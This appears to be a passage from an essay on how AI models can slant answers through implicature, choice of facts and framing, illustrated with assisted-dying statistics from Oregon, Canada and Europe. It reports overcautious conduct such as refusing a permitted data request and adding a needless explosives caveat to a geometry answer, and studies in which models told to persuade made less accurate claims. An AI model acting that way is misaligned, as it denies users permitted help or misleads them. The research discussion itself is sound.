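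### What a mention implies

Readers also draw conclusions from a writer's decision to mention a fact. The British philosopher H. P. Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People in a conversation normally assume that the other person is being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. If a remark seems to fall short, they look for an assumption that would make sense of it. In one of Grice's examples, a driver who has run out of petrol learns from a passer-by that there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is open, because the remark would be useless if it were shut. Grice called this kind of unstated content an *implicature*.

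Leaving out a fact can also imply a judgment. Grice imagined a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher would know if he were good at it and would have said so.

Fisher and colleagues have an example of an AI model in a similar position. A user asks what percentage of a government's budget should go to K-12 education, the American term for schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school. The model avoids giving an opinion and replies that the current allocation is 30%. Fisher and colleagues point out that a user may take this as endorsing the figure. Grice's account suggests how:

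1. The user asked what the share *should* be.
2. The model replied with what the share *is*.
3. A cooperative speaker would give the current share only if it helped to answer the question.
4. It helps most if the current share is about right, or is at least a sensible place to start.
5. So the model seems to think that about 30% is reasonable.

According to Grice, a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding something, as in "There's a garage round the corner, though it may be shut." The model could likewise add that the current figure doesn't show what the figure ought to be. This should work better than a disclaimer attached to a thick term. In Willemsen and Reuter's experiment, participants saw little contradiction when a speaker took back something her words only suggested. But 30% is still the only number the user has, and she may well reason from it.

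Fisher and colleagues also consider a safer evasion, stating that K-12 education serves students aged 5 to 18. That reply would avoid accusations of bias but wouldn't help anyone set a budget. A better answer would add facts that support other conclusions, such as what similar governments spend, what the last increase paid for and which services would lose money if schools got more.

The fewer facts an answer includes, the more strongly it implies that each one matters. If an assistant lists twenty facts about assisted dying, a reader won't read much into the inclusion of any one of them. If it gives three, she will assume it chose them because they are the ones that matter.

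### Verdicts made of facts

An assistant can convey a complete verdict without stating it. OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, from 2024, illustrated its rule against trying to change anyone's mind with an approved answer to a user who asks whether fentanyl, a powerful opioid, is bad. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the answer accurate but "highly disingenuous". He thought the right answer was yes, and that the approved one was a very long way of telling the user that the drug is bad and that he should stop, without quite saying so.

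Mowshowitz is right about what the answer conveys. In this case the assistant should state the verdict openly, because hardly any informed person disputes that taking street fentanyl is very dangerous or that dying of an overdose is bad. Implying a verdict through the choice of facts would be much worse on assisted dying. An assistant that listed only botched deaths and grieving relatives would be implying a verdict that millions of people reject, without stating an opinion the reader could argue with.

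The fentanyl question also requires choosing which facts to mention. Doctors prescribe the drug for severe pain, often in cancer patients, and an answer that covered only overdoses might frighten a patient out of using a patch she needs. Someone who buys pills from a dealer could be endangered by an answer that covered only medical uses.

In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks, "should I buy Acme stock?" In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice, then says that most people's financial goals are better served by broad index funds than by individual stocks. Most users will understand that as "probably not", so the assistant is still giving advice, though the advice is sensible.

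Caveats are also facts that someone chooses to mention. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces a question from OpenAI's February 2025 *Model Spec*. The user asks for scores on the SAT, an American college-entrance test, broken down by students' ethnicity and their parents' education. OpenAI wants the assistant to look up the figures and give them, and counts a refusal as a violation.

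Writers who give such figures often want to add a caveat, for instance that the gaps partly reflect unequal schools and family incomes. The caveat is relevant because readers may otherwise mistake a difference in scores for a difference in inborn ability. But it also favours one explanation over others, and readers may wonder why these figures came with an explanation when others they asked for did not. A more even-handed caveat is that averages can't show what caused a gap and that scores vary widely within every group. If the assistant also discusses causes, it should apply the same standard of evidence as it does to any other factual claim.

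This user had already done some of the selecting by asking about parental education as well as ethnicity, which gave her two patterns to compare. If someone asked only about ethnicity, the assistant would have to decide whether to volunteer the pattern for parental education.

A caveat can even imply something about the user. In another approved answer, the assistant calculates the volume of a spherical bomb, then notes that explosives can involve serious safety risks. Everyone already knows that, so a user with a geometry problem may reasonably ask why the assistant thought he needed to hear it.

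### Ten facts, or five of them

Suppose a user asks whether palliative care improves after a country legalises assisted dying. This is an empirical question, so we can calculate how the choice of facts to mention would affect the user's confidence that care improves. Say ten established facts are relevant, such as changes in hospice funding or in how many patients die in severe pain.

The *likelihood ratio* of a fact is the probability of observing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of observing it if the hypothesis is false. Five of our ten facts have a likelihood ratio of 2, which favours the hypothesis, and the other five have a ratio of 1/2, which counts against it to the same degree. If the facts are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, the reader can apply Bayes' theorem by multiplying her starting odds by each ratio.

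She starts at even odds, or 1 to 1. If the assistant gives her all ten facts, her new odds are

1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1,

so she stays at 50%. If it gives her four facts in favour and one against, her odds are

1 × 2⁴ × (1/2) = 8,

or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, about 89%.

Everything in the shorter answer is true, and it even includes a counterargument. An assistant with the opposite leaning could give another reader one fact in favour and four against, which would leave her at 11%. The two readers would disagree sharply about palliative care, although the evidence as a whole favours neither view.

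In practice, facts are rarely independent. If a government puts more money into hospices, they will probably hire more nurses, so the rise in staff adds little evidence beyond the rise in funding. A reader who treats the two as separate evidence will overreact even if the facts were selected without slant, and a writer who fills an answer with overlapping facts for one side makes the slant worse.

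### Why readers rarely correct for selection

A reader who knew how the writer chose the five facts could correct for the selection. Suppose she knows that there are ten facts, and that this writer always reports four in favour of the hypothesis and one against if the ten allow it. She can then infer only that between four and nine of the ten facts favour the hypothesis, because the writer would report the same mix in each of those cases.

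The ratios of 2 and 1/2 hold if each fact had a 2/3 chance of being favourable when the hypothesis is true and a 1/3 chance when it is false. The chance of between four and nine favourable facts is then about 96% if the hypothesis is true and 44% if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of about 69%.

Now suppose she knows that the writer always reports the five facts most favourable to the hypothesis. He would have left out the one unfavourable fact if he had had a fifth favourable one, so she can infer that only four of the ten facts favour the hypothesis and six count against it. Her odds fall to 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4, a probability of 20%.

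| What the reader believes about the five facts | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| They are all the evidence there is | 89% |
| The writer always gives four for and one against if he can | 69% |
| The writer always gives the five most favourable facts | 20% |

The same five sentences can therefore justify anything from 20% to 89%, depending on what the reader knows about the writer. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed a related result in 1981. A seller who can't lie gains nothing by hiding a product's faults if buyers know what he knows and what he wants, because they will treat his silence as bad news.

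Users of an AI assistant seldom know how many facts it left out or how it chose which ones to mention, and it may not follow any single rule. It has no party membership to indicate its leanings, and it might lean one way on taxes and another on immigration. Omissions are easier to allow for when a chatbot belongs to a store. In one of OpenAI's examples, a store tells its assistant not to bring up other stores or their products, which shoppers on the store's own site would expect. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about assisted dying has no similar clue about what it might leave out.

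One-sided evidence may sway people even when they know it is one-sided. In 1996 the psychologists Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky reported experiments in which people read about legal disputes and predicted how a jury would decide. Some participants knew they were seeing only one side's arguments. They still leaned towards that side, and they were more confident in their predictions than people who had read both sides.

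### Oregon's list of reasons

Oregon's health authority publishes a table each year of the concerns behind assisted deaths in the state. For each patient, the doctor who wrote the prescription reports which of seven listed concerns contributed to the request, and can choose more than one. These are the results for 2023.

| Concern | Share of patients who died |
|---|---|
| Losing autonomy | 92% |
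| Being less able to do enjoyable things | 88% |
| Loss of dignity | 64% |
| Losing control of bodily functions | 47% |
| Being a burden on family, friends or caregivers | 43% |
| Inadequate pain control, or concern about it | 34% |
| Financial implications of treatment | 8% |

The figures change from year to year, so an assistant should look up the newest report, but those for 2023 show how much depends on which facts a writer selects. One writer could report that 92% of patients were concerned about losing autonomy and only 8% about money. Another could use the same official table, just as correctly, to report that 43% were concerned about being a burden. Readers of the first report would probably imagine self-possessed people making a choice, while readers of the second might imagine people who felt they ought to get out of the way.

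At least 35% of the patients must have had both concerns, since 92% and 43% add up to 135%. The two sentences make it seem as if there were two rival kinds of patient, when often the same person had several reasons.

The table also doesn't show what each concern meant to the patient. A wish not to be a burden could come from a relative's hints or from a lifelong habit of looking after others. The figure for concern about autonomy looks like the supporters' best, but it worries some disability advocates, who need daily help themselves and object to the idea that needing it is a reason to die. Since doctors report the concerns, the figures leave out anything a patient kept from her doctor.

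Values influence which facts get recorded before any assistant sees the data. Someone in Oregon chose the seven concerns on the form, and none of them covers loneliness or pressure from relatives. Canada's annual reports do have a category for isolation or loneliness. An assistant that relied on Oregon's table alone couldn't tell a user how many patients were lonely, and a user who saw seven official categories might assume that loneliness had never come up. A summary of a table like this is more useful if it briefly mentions what the table doesn't cover.

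### What AI systems do

Published research has not cleanly separated the choice of facts from the other ways a model's answer can slant. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, comes fairly close because it began with requests that sound purely factual. The researchers asked 19 language models to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the six official UN languages. Each model then judged how positively or negatively its own description portrayed the person.

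Models from different parts of the world favoured different kinds of politician, and the same model could portray a person differently in different languages. The American models also differed from one another, especially over figures associated with progressive causes. A facts-only instruction might not remove such differences. For example, a short biography of Margaret Thatcher could mention either that inflation fell while she was Britain's prime minister or that unemployment rose to over three million.

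The ratings don't show how much of the difference came from the selection of facts, because loaded words and open praise also affect them. There is no correct score for a politician, and a description of a dictator should look worse than one of a popular reformer, so only the differences between models and languages are informative. The models also assessed their own descriptions, which is a weakness because a model may not detect its own slant.

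*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a position using different strategies, then measured how far participants' opinions moved. Telling a model to fill its messages with facts and evidence worked best, ahead of strategies such as appealing to the participant's moral values. It was about 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

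The team also assessed 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that what made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to focus on information.

A factual tone therefore doesn't protect people from one-sided influence. The experiments can't show how far true facts alone would have moved people, since many of the claims were false. They also don't show what happens when an assistant tries to inform rather than persuade, because these models had instructions to win the argument. And people who change their minds after learning something have often done nothing wrong. The worry is that a model will lean one way without being instructed to, and will select many facts and state them so confidently that users have no reason to discount them.

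### Rules for selecting facts

A developer could tell an assistant to choose facts *in proportion to the evidence*. The value behind this rule is accuracy, meaning that a reader should end up believing roughly what the evidence as a whole supports. The rule suits empirical questions but is harder to follow than it sounds. The table extends the ten-fact example to two cases where the evidence favours the hypothesis.

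| Facts for and against | Reader sees all ten | Reader sees half, in proportion | Reader sees the two best facts on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 4 against | 80% | 67% (3 for, 2 against) | 50% |
| 8 for, 2 against | 98% | 89% (4 for, 1 against) | 50% |

A proportional sample keeps the balance between the two sides but shows less evidence than there is, so it leaves readers less confident than they should be. Giving four facts for and one against, which misled the reader when the evidence was evenly split, makes the reader too cautious when the evidence is eight to two. An assistant can fix this by describing the evidence as a whole before giving examples, as in "Most of the evidence suggests that palliative care improves."

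The rule doesn't determine which facts to include when the user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, because there is no single hypothesis for the facts to support. It also favours topics that have been easy to study and that someone has been willing to fund.

Another rule is to give *each side's best facts*, as judged by well-informed people on that side. This is fair to the people in the dispute, much as a court hears both parties. The rule works well for moral questions. It would have put palliative care into the first draft on assisted dying, since many opponents consider it essential. On empirical questions it can go badly wrong, as the last column of the table shows. Fisher and colleagues call this danger "both-sidesism", and warn that an answer that tries to include every perspective can also overload the reader. Someone must also decide who counts as a side. Disability activists,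 hospice doctors and Catholic bishops may all oppose a bill but disagree about which fact best supports their position.

A third possibility is to mention *the facts that might change the user's decision*. A member of parliament who is drafting a bill would want to know how other countries check that requests are voluntary. A woman whose father is ill would want to know whether he is eligible, how long the process takes and what else could relieve his symptoms. This rule serves the user's purposes and avoids wasting her time.

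Its weakness is that the assistant may have to guess those purposes. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version of the *Model Spec*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her those assumptions and lets her correct them. Users can also ask for a particular political perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

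In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes an example in which a user who once described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The approved answer explains what the decision does and reports what supporters and critics think of it. The rejected answer says that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. Mowshowitz comments that calling yourself a committed Democrat is not a request for biased coverage. That seems right, because an assistant can use someone's wish for predictable hours to decide what to compare, while knowing his party only helps it guess which conclusion he would enjoy.

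An assistant that follows this rule strictly might still leave out too much. If a user believes that competent adults have an absolute right to choose when they die, facts about patients who feel like a burden probably won't change her vote, but Weber would still want her to see them.

Finally, the assistant can *disclose the criterion* it used. The value here is openness, and the rule assumes that readers will use what they learn. Brenner and colleagues' results suggest that many won't use it fully. Fisher and colleagues note that labelling an answer as biased doesn't remove the harm that the bias can do. Disclosure works best when a reader can check it. For example, if the assistant says "These are all the concerns that doctors reported for more than half of patients", a reader can go to Oregon's table and see that the cut-off excluded concern about being a burden, which was reported for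 43%. She couldn't check "These are the most important facts" in the same way.

The assistant must also have actually used the criterion it names, so it is safer to choose the criterion before writing. Disclosure should also cover instructions from others, because a user can hardly correct for an omission that a developer ordered in secret. OpenAI's October 2025 text bars the assistant from quietly applying higher-level instructions that materially change an answer if doing so would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions marked as confidential.

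These rules work better together than alone. On an assisted-dying question, the assistant can describe the weight of evidence on each empirical point, use each side's best facts to decide which points to cover, drop whatever the user plainly doesn't need, and mention how it chose. For a user who asks why people in Oregon request assisted deaths, that might produce:

Doctors in Oregon usually report several concerns for each patient. In 2023 the most common was losing autonomy (92%), a figure that supporters of the state's assisted dying law often cite. Opponents often cite the 43% of patients who were concerned about being a burden. Many patients had both concerns. Pain, or the fear of it, was a factor for 34%. The seven concerns listed on Oregon's form don't include loneliness or pressure from relatives.

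Both sides could still complain about this paragraph. A supporter might want it to mention that most of these patients were already receiving hospice care, and an opponent might want it to mention how few of them saw a psychiatrist. Both facts are true, and a longer answer should probably include them.

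## Presenting numbers, order and comparisons

After choosing the facts and the words, a writer can still favour a conclusion by how they arrange them. They could report the Taiwanese survey on assisted dying as 82.6% in favour or as 17.4% not in favour. They could put it before or after the arguments against legalisation, and next to the Chinese survey, which found even more support, or the Malaysian one, which found mostly opposition. All of these versions would be accurate. A *framing effect* occurs when presenting the same or similar information differently changes people's judgments.

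Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, follows the political scientist James Druckman in distinguishing two kinds of framing. *Equivalence framing* states the same information in two ways that imply each other, like the two versions of the Taiwanese result. *Emphasis framing* draws attention to different aspects of a subject. In Druckman's example, a speaker can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a public expense.

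Someone who changes her mind because of an equivalence frame seems to have made a mistake, since she has learned nothing new. An emphasis frame may give her a good reason to change it, since a policy's cost, for example, is relevant to whether a government should adopt it. The most extreme way to shift emphasis is to leave a fact out, but a writer can also shift it while including every fact, through the order she puts them in and the comparisons she draws.

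Equivalence is easy to lose in rewriting. If an editor changes "17.4% not in favour" to "17.4% against", the undecided respondents become opponents.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem of Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The two psychologists asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read these descriptions:

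- Program A will save 200 people.
- Program B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Another group of 155 read the same story with these descriptions:

- Under Program C, 400 people will die.
- Under Program D, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

Programs A and C are the same, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same. But 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

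Tversky and Kahneman explained this with *prospect theory*, which they had published two years earlier. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. A square root has this shape, so we can use it as a rough illustration. In terms of lives saved, the certain option is worth √200, or about 14.1, while the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2. The certain option looks better. In terms of deaths, the certain option costs √400 = 20, while the gamble costs 2/3 × √600, or about 16.3, so now the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

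A year later Tversky and three physicians, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), found a similar effect in a medical choice. For *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, they asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage:

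| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die, with surgery killing 10 at the start and radiation killing none. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero looks like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients, so expertise offers little protection against it.

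### How large the effect is

Later studies of the disease problem usually find a smaller gap than the original 50 points. *Online panels in social science research* reports a replication with people recruited online. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, 73.7% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 41.0% when they were described as deaths. On another service, Prime Panels, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1%. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but that made no clear difference.

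Kühberger's review estimates the typical effect in problems of this type at about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the size of the Prime Panels gap. If the two groups there were otherwise alike, the wording determined the answers of at least a quarter of the participants, which is a lot for a change that adds no information. Wording has an unusually large effect in this problem, though, because both programmes save 200 people on average and participants have no earlier opinion about them. It would probably have less effect on someone with a settled view on assisted dying.

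The effect also depends on what a frame describes. Kühberger considers it robust when people judge a single feature of something, such as beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat, though it can shrink or disappear once people have tried the product. Meta-analyses find an effect close to zero when messages stress the benefits of doing something or the harm of not doing it. A writer therefore has more reason to worry about "82.6% in favour" than about choosing between "signing an advance directive lets your doctors know your wishes" and "without one, your doctors may not know your wishes".

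Incomplete descriptions may explain the framing effect in the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean *at least* 200. In 2024 Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou reported that mismatches between the option descriptions explain part of the effect but not all of it. A replication by DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, supports the finding that they don't explain all of it. A complete description can still use only one set of terms, as in "200 will be saved and 400 will not be saved". So an assistant can't assume that giving the full figures makes its wording harmless.

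### What a speaker's wording gives away

Tversky and Kahneman treated these reversals as failures of rationality. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that responding to an equivalence frame can be reasonable, because a speaker's choice of wording is itself evidence. They called this *information leakage*.

A simple case is a glass with water up to the middle. "Half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, but people tend to say "half empty" when the glass used to be full. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. People asked for a "half-empty" cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full than people asked for a "half-full" cup. Listeners correctly took the wording as a clue to the cup's history.

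Sher and McKenzie claim that speakers describe things by whatever has increased relative to their reference point (what they consider normal or expected). A surgeon who thinks an operation is dangerous is more likely to mention the patients who die.

Suppose that surgeons use the death wording 60% of the time for operations that they consider riskier than usual, and 30% of the time for other operations. (These numbers are invented.) A patient who thinks the two kinds equally likely then hears her surgeon say that 10 in 100 patients die. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he considers the operation riskier than usual is

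0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%.

If he had said that 90 in 100 survive, it would be

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7) = 36%.

She has reason to feel more worried after the death wording, although the two statements are logically equivalent.

This explanation fits some framing effects better than others. In the lung cancer study, each participant read about both treatments in the same wording, so it is hard to see how the wording could have revealed which one the researchers thought better. But if Sher and McKenzie are even partly right, any single frame suggests something about what the writer expects. An assistant that writes "5% of people who died in Canada had medical assistance in dying" seems to think 5% is worth remarking on. "95% of people who died in Canada did so without medical assistance in dying" sounds meant to reassure someone who feared a much higher figure. Words such as "only", "already" and "as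 many as" set a reference point more openly, and an assistant can delete them.

Leakage is a bigger problem when the speaker is a language model. The surgeon's wording is useful evidence because it depends on what he knows about other operations. A model's wording may depend on the user's question or on which phrase was common in its training data. A reader who relies on the model's wording as they would on the surgeon's could learn something false.

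The calculation also suggests a partial solution, which is to use a fixed format. If surgeons always reported deaths, whatever they thought of the operation, and the patient knew this, both probabilities in the first formula would be 1 and the patient's estimate would stay at 50%.

### Relative and absolute risk

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots compared with older ones. Studies had found that about 1 in 7,000 women taking the older pills developed a clot, and about 2 in 7,000 taking the newer ones. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues use the case to show how the same change can look large or small depending on how it is presented.

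The *relative* increase in risk is the change divided by the starting risk:

(2/7,000 − 1/7,000) / (1/7,000) = 1, or 100%.

The *absolute* increase is the change itself:

2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points.

Many women heard "100%" and stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy also carries a higher risk of clots than the newer pills.

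"The risk doubled" and "the risk rose by 1 in 7,000" are not equivalent frames, because neither implies the other. The absolute increase equals the starting risk multiplied by the relative increase, so a reader needs the starting risk to convert between them. If the starting risk had been 1 in 10, a doubling would have meant one more clot for every ten women. A writer who gives only the relative figure leaves out the number readers most need to judge their own risk.

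Absolute figures can also mislead if they are the only ones an answer gives. An extra risk of 1 in 7,000 is easy for one woman to dismiss. But a regulator choosing between two equally effective pills should care that if a million women took the newer pills, about 143 would get clots they would have avoided on the older ones.

### One year of Canadian figures

A writer reporting Canada's official figures on assisted dying faces all of these choices. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) records that 16,499 people received medical assistance in dying (MAID) in 2024, or 5.1% of everyone who died that year. 2024 was still the latest year available in June 2026, according to *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (Ireland, 2026).

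A count of 16,499 deaths sounds large, but few readers know how many Canadians die each year. It is about 1 in 20 of all deaths in Canada, or about 4 in 10,000 of the country's roughly 41 million people. The share of deaths is the most informative rate because everyone dies once. If it stayed the same, about 1 in 20 Canadians would eventually die this way. The 4 in 10,000 figure is the chance of dying this way in a single year, averaged over a population that includes children and healthy adults.

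There are even more ways to present the trend. The table uses Health Canada's yearly counts, and the third column is the difference from the year before.

| Year | Assisted deaths | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,461 | – | – |
| 2020 | 7,469 | 2,008 | 36.8% |
| 2021 | 10,066 | 2,597 | 34.8% |
| 2022 | 13,199 | 3,133 | 31.1% |
| 2023 | 15,427 | 2,228 | 16.9% |
| 2024 | 16,499 | 1,072 | 6.9% |

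One writer could report that growth in assisted deaths has slowed every year since 2020, and another that the number has tripled since 2019. In 2021 and 2022, the percentage growth fell even though the yearly increase got bigger.

Official wording isn't always neutral. Health Canada describes the change in the share of deaths since 2023 as "a small (0.4%) increase". The share rose from 4.7% to 5.1%, which is an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or about 8.5% in relative terms. "Small" is also a judgment, which an assistant should avoid copying.

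An opponent can make a small group look fast-growing in the same way. In 2021 Canada extended assisted dying to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. *Annual report shows increase in Canada's assisted deaths*, by Flanders for the American anti-abortion group Live Action, lists as a key point that deaths of people "not considered terminal" rose 17% in a year. That is correct, and the increase was 107 people, from 625 to 732. Those 732 made up 4.4% of assisted deaths and about 0.2% of all deaths in Canada. Supporters might prefer to cite the 0.2%, but an opponent who thinks the law should never have covered these people can fairly reply that 732 is too many.

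Ritchie (2025), reporting for the Canadian Press, summarized the overall trend in one sentence, saying that more Canadians choose assisted dying each year but the rate of growth has slowed. An assistant could also state both facts together.

### Compared with what?

Readers need a comparison to judge whether Canada's 5.1% share of deaths is high or low. In the Netherlands the share in 2024 was 5.8%, from 9,958 reported cases, according to *Toelichting euthanasiemeldingen*, an official Dutch note on the figures. In Belgium it was 3.6%, according to the country's Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia. Canada had the most cases of the three but the second-highest share. In Oregon, which has a narrower law, the share was under 1% in 2023. A writer can make Canada's share look ordinary by comparing it only with the Netherlands, or extreme by comparing it only with Oregon.

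The years also need to match. The Dutch and Belgian shares for 2025 are already available, at 6.0% and 4%. Comparing them with Canada's 2024 share would make Canada look lower relative to both countries than it was that year.

Some comparisons imply a moral argument. In September 2026 The Western Journal's *More Citizens Killed by Assisted Suicide in Gun-Hating Canada* compared the 16,499 Canadian deaths with 15,364 gun homicides in the United States. The comparison groups people who asked to die with murder victims, which assumes what opponents of euthanasia have to argue for. Using rates instead of raw counts wouldn't fix this. The United States has more than eight times as many people, so rates would make Canada's figure look even larger next to the American one, as the article points out.

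Vachon, who also criticises the Canadian law, accepts in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* (2026) that the gun comparison is poor and proposes comparing Canada with other countries that allow assisted dying. This comparison is better because people on both sides can learn from it. She calls MAID the country's sixth-leading cause of death, whereas ARPA Canada's *Health Canada Releases 6th Annual Report on MAID* (2025) ranks it fifth. ARPA Canada, a Christian advocacy group, includes abortion in its list of causes of death, which assumes that a fetus counts as a person who died.

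Health Canada objects to any such ranking. Under World Health Organization rules, the cause of death is the disease or injury that began the events leading to it, so a cancer patient who receives MAID has died of cancer. ARPA Canada rejects this, and the lethal drug did end the patient's life at that moment. But an assistant can say how common assisted deaths are without resolving the dispute, by giving their share of all deaths. That share gives readers the same sense of scale as a ranking and doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

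### Order and inherited wording in language models

Order can matter even when the content is identical. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list describing someone as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. They formed a better impression of the person than people who heard the same six words in reverse order.

The order of information can sway a language model, as it did two models in Peters and colleagues' German test, and the model can then pass the slant on in what it writes. In 2025, Abeer Alessa and colleagues tested several families of models on summarising and found that about 22% of the summaries changed the tone of the original, and about 6% leaned too heavily on its opening. If a parliamentary debate on assisted dying opens with the bill's sponsor, an assistant's summary may give the sponsor's case more weight than it had in the debate.

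Models can also adopt the user's framing. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used controversies described on Wikipedia to build about 115,000 pairs of prompts that ask a model to defend opposite sides. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops do workers more harm than good, and its partner asks why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Another model then scored how well the two answers agreed, from 0 for flat contradiction to 100 for full agreement. Refusing both prompts counted as full agreement.

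Three Claude models scored between 66 and 69, while the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Refusals explain some of the gap for Claude Haiku 3.5, which refused about 30% of the prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost as well while refusing under 7%. The judge was imperfect, giving an average of 82 to pairs written to agree completely, where human raters gave 99. Reversing the order in which it read the two answers typically shifted a model's score by only about two points.

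A low score isn't necessarily a fault, because the prompts ask for one side, and a user who wants the case for sweatshops may know there is a case against. The result is more troubling when the user didn't mean to choose a side. A 2025 study of moral dilemmas by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues is closer to that situation. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so a model's advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Gupta and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models are far more sensitive to framing than people are. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that emotional wording also influences its own models.

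On assisted dying, one user might ask "Why are so many Canadians being euthanised?" and another "Isn't assisted dying still rare in Canada?" Both need the same figures. If an assistant opens by telling the first user that cases have tripled since 2019 and the second that the rate is 4 in 10,000, it has let the wording of each question slant its answer.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give both frames, as in "Of every 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 10 die," so that the reader doesn't have to work out either number. McNeil and colleagues hoped that awareness of framing would reduce bias, but DeKay found that complete descriptions can still produce a framing effect. Giving both frames also takes more words, and one frame still has to come first, so it makes most sense for the one or two numbers on which a decision depends.

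*Absolute numbers with a stated denominator* guard against the pill problem. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that people understood frequencies such as "5 in 100" somewhat better than percentages, and that the same reduction in risk seemed larger and more persuasive when stated in relative rather than absolute terms.

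Numbers don't remove the effect of positive or negative wording. In an experiment from *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, participants chose between two drugs after reading a replication rate framed positively or negatively. When the rate was given as "4 of 10", 82% chose one particular drug under the positive frame and 36% chose it under the negative frame. When the rate was given as 43%, the shares were 80% and 43%, a slightly smaller gap.

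Denominators should also stay the same within an answer. "1 in 20" and "1 in 17" are hard to compare, and a hurried reader may think the first is larger. "51 in 1,000" and "58 in 1,000" are clumsier but easier to compare.

A developer can also *fix the comparison class* in advance, for instance by always comparing a country with others that have similar laws, in the same year. This should reduce leakage, because readers can infer little about the assistant's view of a result from a comparison it would have made anyway. However, a standard comparison will sometimes be less useful than one chosen for the question, since a user in Oregon, for example, may care much more about Oregon than about Belgium.

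An assistant can vary the order in which it presents the two sides, so that the same side does not come first in millions of conversations. Some American states rotate candidates' names on ballots for the same reason. Rotation does not help an individual reader, who sees only one order. It also makes answers harder to compare, and it does not suit material with a natural order, since an objection makes little sense before the argument it answers.

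If a user asks whether assisted dying is common in Canada, these remedies might produce:

In 2024, 51 of every 1,000 people who died in Canada had an assisted death, and 949 did not. The year before, the figure was 47 in 1,000. In 2024, it was 58 in the Netherlands and 36 in Belgium, which both have older laws. The number of assisted deaths in Canada rose by 2,228 in 2023 and by 1,072 in 2024.

The answer leaves out "common" and "rare", since the user can decide which word fits. If she wanted only a quick figure for a conversation, the first sentence would be enough.

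## Deciding whether to withhold, condition or give a judgment

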